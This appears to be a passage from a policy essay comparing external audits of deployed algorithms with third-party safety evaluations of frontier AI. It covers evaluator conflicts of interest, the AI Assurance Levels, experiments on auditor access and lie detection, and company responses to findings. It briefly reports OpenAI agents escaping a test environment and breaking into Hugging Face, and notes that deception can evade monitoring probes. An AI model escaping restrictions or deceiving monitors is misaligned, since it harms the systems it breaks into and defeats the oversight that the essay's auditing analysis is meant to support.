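Those who defend having developers pay for audits can reply that companies pay their auditors in finance too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a firm, and the firm pays for it even when the regulator chooses the reviewer. In the United States, drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and made companies fund it through compulsory fees, but still let companies pay their own auditors.

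These examples show that a company's money need not ruin an audit, but they also involve an authority that can demand a review, or check the reviewer's work, without the company's consent. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing has compulsory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight, which reduce the pressure on auditors without removing it. AI evaluation has little of this so far. Who chooses the evaluator and who can punish a bad one probably matter more than who pays.

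Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, and Kalkar and her co-authors belong to organisations involved in AI evaluation. These groups would get more work if the reforms made more evaluation compulsory. Their arguments may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to give weight to the precedents from other industries.

### Evaluators' ties to effective altruism and the labs

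Some critics say that evaluators who refuse developers' money are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for ties to both this movement and the companies they would oversee. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

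METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. A spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer SE Gyges, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

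In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht is more concerned about shared funders. Many prominent evaluators have the same funders as policy groups that lobby for more evaluations, so opponents can say that the lobbyists are securing work for their sister organisations. He proposes separating evaluation from lobbying by making evaluators ordinary businesses without a political mission, which government institutes or civil-society groups would hire.

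METR's answer deals with money but not personal ties. Those ties could bias its findings in either direction. A committed effective altruist might exaggerate a danger, while a friend of a developer's staff might play it down. Leicht suggests that alarming results can suit both sides, because a model that seems dangerous also seems capable. None of this shows that any particular METR finding is wrong. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, probably has fewer personal ties in this small field, but Anthropic is paying it.

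### Paying for upkeep

Audit tools need money after they are built, and few funders offer it. The design organisation Superbloom evaluated five years of Mozilla's fellowships and awards, using three surveys and 47 interviews with recipients, funders, Mozilla staff and others. It found that the programmes had launched careers and created lasting networks, but that there were few opportunities for funding afterwards. Companies paid more than civil society and recruited more people.

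Superbloom disclosed that it had worked with Mozilla before and that its executive director had mentored a Mozilla fellow. Its criticism of the funding gap is still credible because it fits what auditors told Ojewale and colleagues about tools that constantly break. A $50,000 grant can pay for building a working scraper, but not for years of repairs.

Superbloom also found that funders struggle to measure their impact, and advised them to plan from the start how they would collect the data. One of its suggestions was a regularly updated public database of Mozilla's projects. If the database recorded which tools still worked, it would help auditors as well as funders.

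*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should pay to maintain tests of frontier models, as they do for other measurement standards, and that the budget should reflect how fast the models improve. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would set aside money for reusable methods, but only as time-limited grants, which could still leave maintenance unfunded.

Of the groups described here, Epoch AI comes closest to having steady support. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 solely to improve FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. That was more than Mozilla gave any of its eight audit-tool projects.

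## External audits and AI safety evaluation

Outside audits of deployed systems and safety evaluations of frontier models both aim to check a product without relying on its maker's claims, but the two practices developed separately and follow different rules. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues made the case for the audit tradition, with some support from the Mozilla Foundation. They compared 13 audit schemes from fields such as finance, organic food and nursing homes to see what AI auditing could borrow. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is a similar plan for inspecting the leading AI companies.

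The label "third-party" covers very different arrangements. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves it for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones "second-party". Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

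### From choosing a target to acting on the result

| Step | Outside audit of a deployed system | Third-party safety evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The auditor, often after complaints or news reports | Usually the developer, often before a release |
| Access | Public outputs, scraped records and donated data | Mostly outputs, sometimes with safeguards removed or with internal documents |
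| Standard | A law, a company's claim or the auditor's stated expectation | Often the developer's own safety policy |
| Who may publish | The auditor, at some legal risk | The evaluator, within terms agreed with the developer |
| What follows | Publicity, lawsuits or action by a regulator | Mostly whatever the developer decides |

Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms to help auditors choose targets. In one study they cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so a system based on complaints would also have to seek out people who do not complain.

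The two groups disagree about how broad an audit should be. Raji and colleagues want precise questions. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than whether the platform is biased. Brundage and colleagues worry more about audits that are too narrow. An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's public chatbot is safe but miss an internal version with broader permissions. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A narrow question is more likely to produce a finding a court can use, but answering one cannot show that a company is managing its risks overall.

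*Outsider Oversight* describes schemes that all give auditors some confidential access, such as to records or a site. AI auditors usually have no right to such access, and Raji and colleagues consider this the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Even an invited auditor may see little. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models.

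Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most frontier evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, though a few get much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, and the deepest access it granted included a model not trained to refuse harmful requests. Once GPT-5 was released, testers could publish without OpenAI's approval if they ran their tests independently on the released version. That protects their independence, but it does not cover what they learned from the early versions or the model without refusal training.

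Standards for frontier models are still underdeveloped. Existing laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy without specifying what it must achieve, so evaluators often check a company against its own promises. Auditors need clear standards and training, as research in other fields illustrates. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

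The two groups largely agree on institutions. Both want accredited auditors, some legal protection for them, and an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States. Raji had made a similar case in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. Both would publish audit summaries but keep sensitive details confidential. Raji and colleagues, however, would open certification to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, while Brundage and colleagues expect private organisations that sign confidentiality agreements to do most audits. An investigative group such as AI Forensics would fit more easily into Raji's plan.

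### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, auditors accept less of what the company tells them without checking it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment and undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
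| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, sample logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

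At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks on a model and report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-3 would let auditors see every major training run. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company actively trying to cheat, and could one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

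The report recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When it was published, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. One of the first examples of AAL-1 was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The cheapest audit would cost six to twelve times as much as one of Mozilla's $50,000 tool grants.

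Some recent assessments do not fit neatly on this scale. In March 2026 METR carried out the first "embedded assessment", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Evaluators in such an assessment get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR later investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They saw evidence on site that few outsiders see, but had less time than even an AAL-1 audit usually takes.

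### How much access an audit needs

The details of METR's investigation come from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Daniel Ho also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*. The paper's main contribution is a set of experiments on what auditors gain from different resources. The researchers simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence, and later levels added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

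In the fairness test, the probe used 4 to 100 queries at a time to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The target models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data. With probes of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

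Access to a model's internals does little to reduce the number of applicants an auditor needs to measure a gap between groups, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, with 50 applicants in each, the standard error of the measured gap is about 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to about 1 percentage point.

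A dishonest developer might answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different, similar input. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect this in 1,500 small classifiers. The probe's score was how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the model's confidence added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The probe therefore needed more than the answers to beat guessing, but even with all this access it averaged only about 0.7.

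For the third task, detecting lies, the researchers used four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The probe had to distinguish honest replies from false answers that the model gave on instruction to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output, the first an auditor reaches, raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

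The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie two of the models' probes did little better than guessing. An auditor with deep access to a model may therefore still miss an unfamiliar form of deception.

The fairness result is encouraging for tools that audit systems from outside. Data donation and sock-puppet audits collect outputs, which are what a fairness audit mainly needs. A platform may hinder such an audit more by blocking data collection than by keeping its model secret. But real auditors have a harder job than the simulated auditor, which could query a model freely and always knew which group a person belonged to.

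The manipulation result should concern anyone who relies on an interface that the audited company controls, including users of Evaluation Harness who test a model through its developer's servers. CheckFirst's CrossOver is a partial defence because it compares a platform's official data feed with what simulated users saw. If the platform doctored the feed, the two should differ. Goyal and colleagues did not test this kind of cross-check. Their classifiers also took only five inputs, so their figures may not hold for a large recommendation system.

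One proposal is that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together. A company that refuses to expose its model's internals might offer more data instead. That seems a reasonable exchange in a fairness audit, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the answers.

### What companies do with the findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

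The researchers judged 179 findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure does not show that companies ignored the findings. To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. Fixing a problem quietly would not count, nor would announcing a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Developers sometimes have good reason to stay silent, since describing a safeguard in detail can help people get around it. Some may also have already been working on a problem when the outside report appeared.

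The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an evaluation made a difference, which is a serious gap in a field that depends on voluntary cooperation. Casper and colleagues conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes would help. *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which Casper also contributed, makes similar proposals. Raji and colleagues offer separate support for follow-up, pointing out that repeated audits of Facebook showed the company was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after it had said it would stop.

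### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December they agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

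The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors, who may also start work before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. If each company also sets its auditor's scope and access, the arrangement will closely resemble the one that Raji and colleagues considered hard to distinguish from self-assessment.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit. Brundage and colleagues think a yearly or twice-yearly review suits things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, but warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit could check whether a company follows its procedures, but additional reviews would be needed to keep up with new models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

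*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that more assessment is not necessarily better. It says a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk or the harms that most affect people, or could protect companies more than the public. The December pledge leaves it mostly to the companies and their auditors to avoid these failures.

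### Present harms and the burden of proof

Critics of safety evaluation say that it neglects harms people already suffer. The scope that Brundage and colleagues chose lends this some support. They checked their risk categories against 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. A conventional tenant-screening program could therefore deny many people homes without ever coming under a frontier audit. Brundage and colleagues also judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and that companies' own policies cover them only in part.

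Defenders can answer that present and future harms are harder to separate than this suggests. The categories in *Frontier AI Auditing* include fraud, sexual images made without consent, and the encouragement of self-harm, which would cover AI Forensics' audit of Grok. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a real harm, and testing whether agents can escape their restrictions is directly relevant to it. Specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons should not have to audit rental software as well. The problem arises when lawmakers treat frontier audits as a substitute for audits of ordinary automated decisions, which leaves that work to outside groups with little money and no right to data.

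A related dispute is whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe or evaluators should have to prove that it is dangerous. If developers can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the burden falls on evaluators, who have limited time and access. Finding nothing in three weeks is weak evidence of safety. The United States reversed this burden for medicines by requiring approval before sale, after sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Critics want AI developers to similarly show that their products are safe.

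Unlike a drug, which has a defined use, a general-purpose model has countless uses, and no one has agreed what evidence would be enough to show that it is safe. A strict demand for proof could block useful models, or just encourage companies to produce persuasive paperwork. Outsiders who accuse a company of breaking the law should also expect to provide evidence, as AI Forensics did in the Meta advertising case.

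*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the developer write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and that the auditor test it. If the developer withholds information without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. This is fairer than asking outsiders to prove a danger they cannot see, though it depends on auditors who can afford to lose the client.
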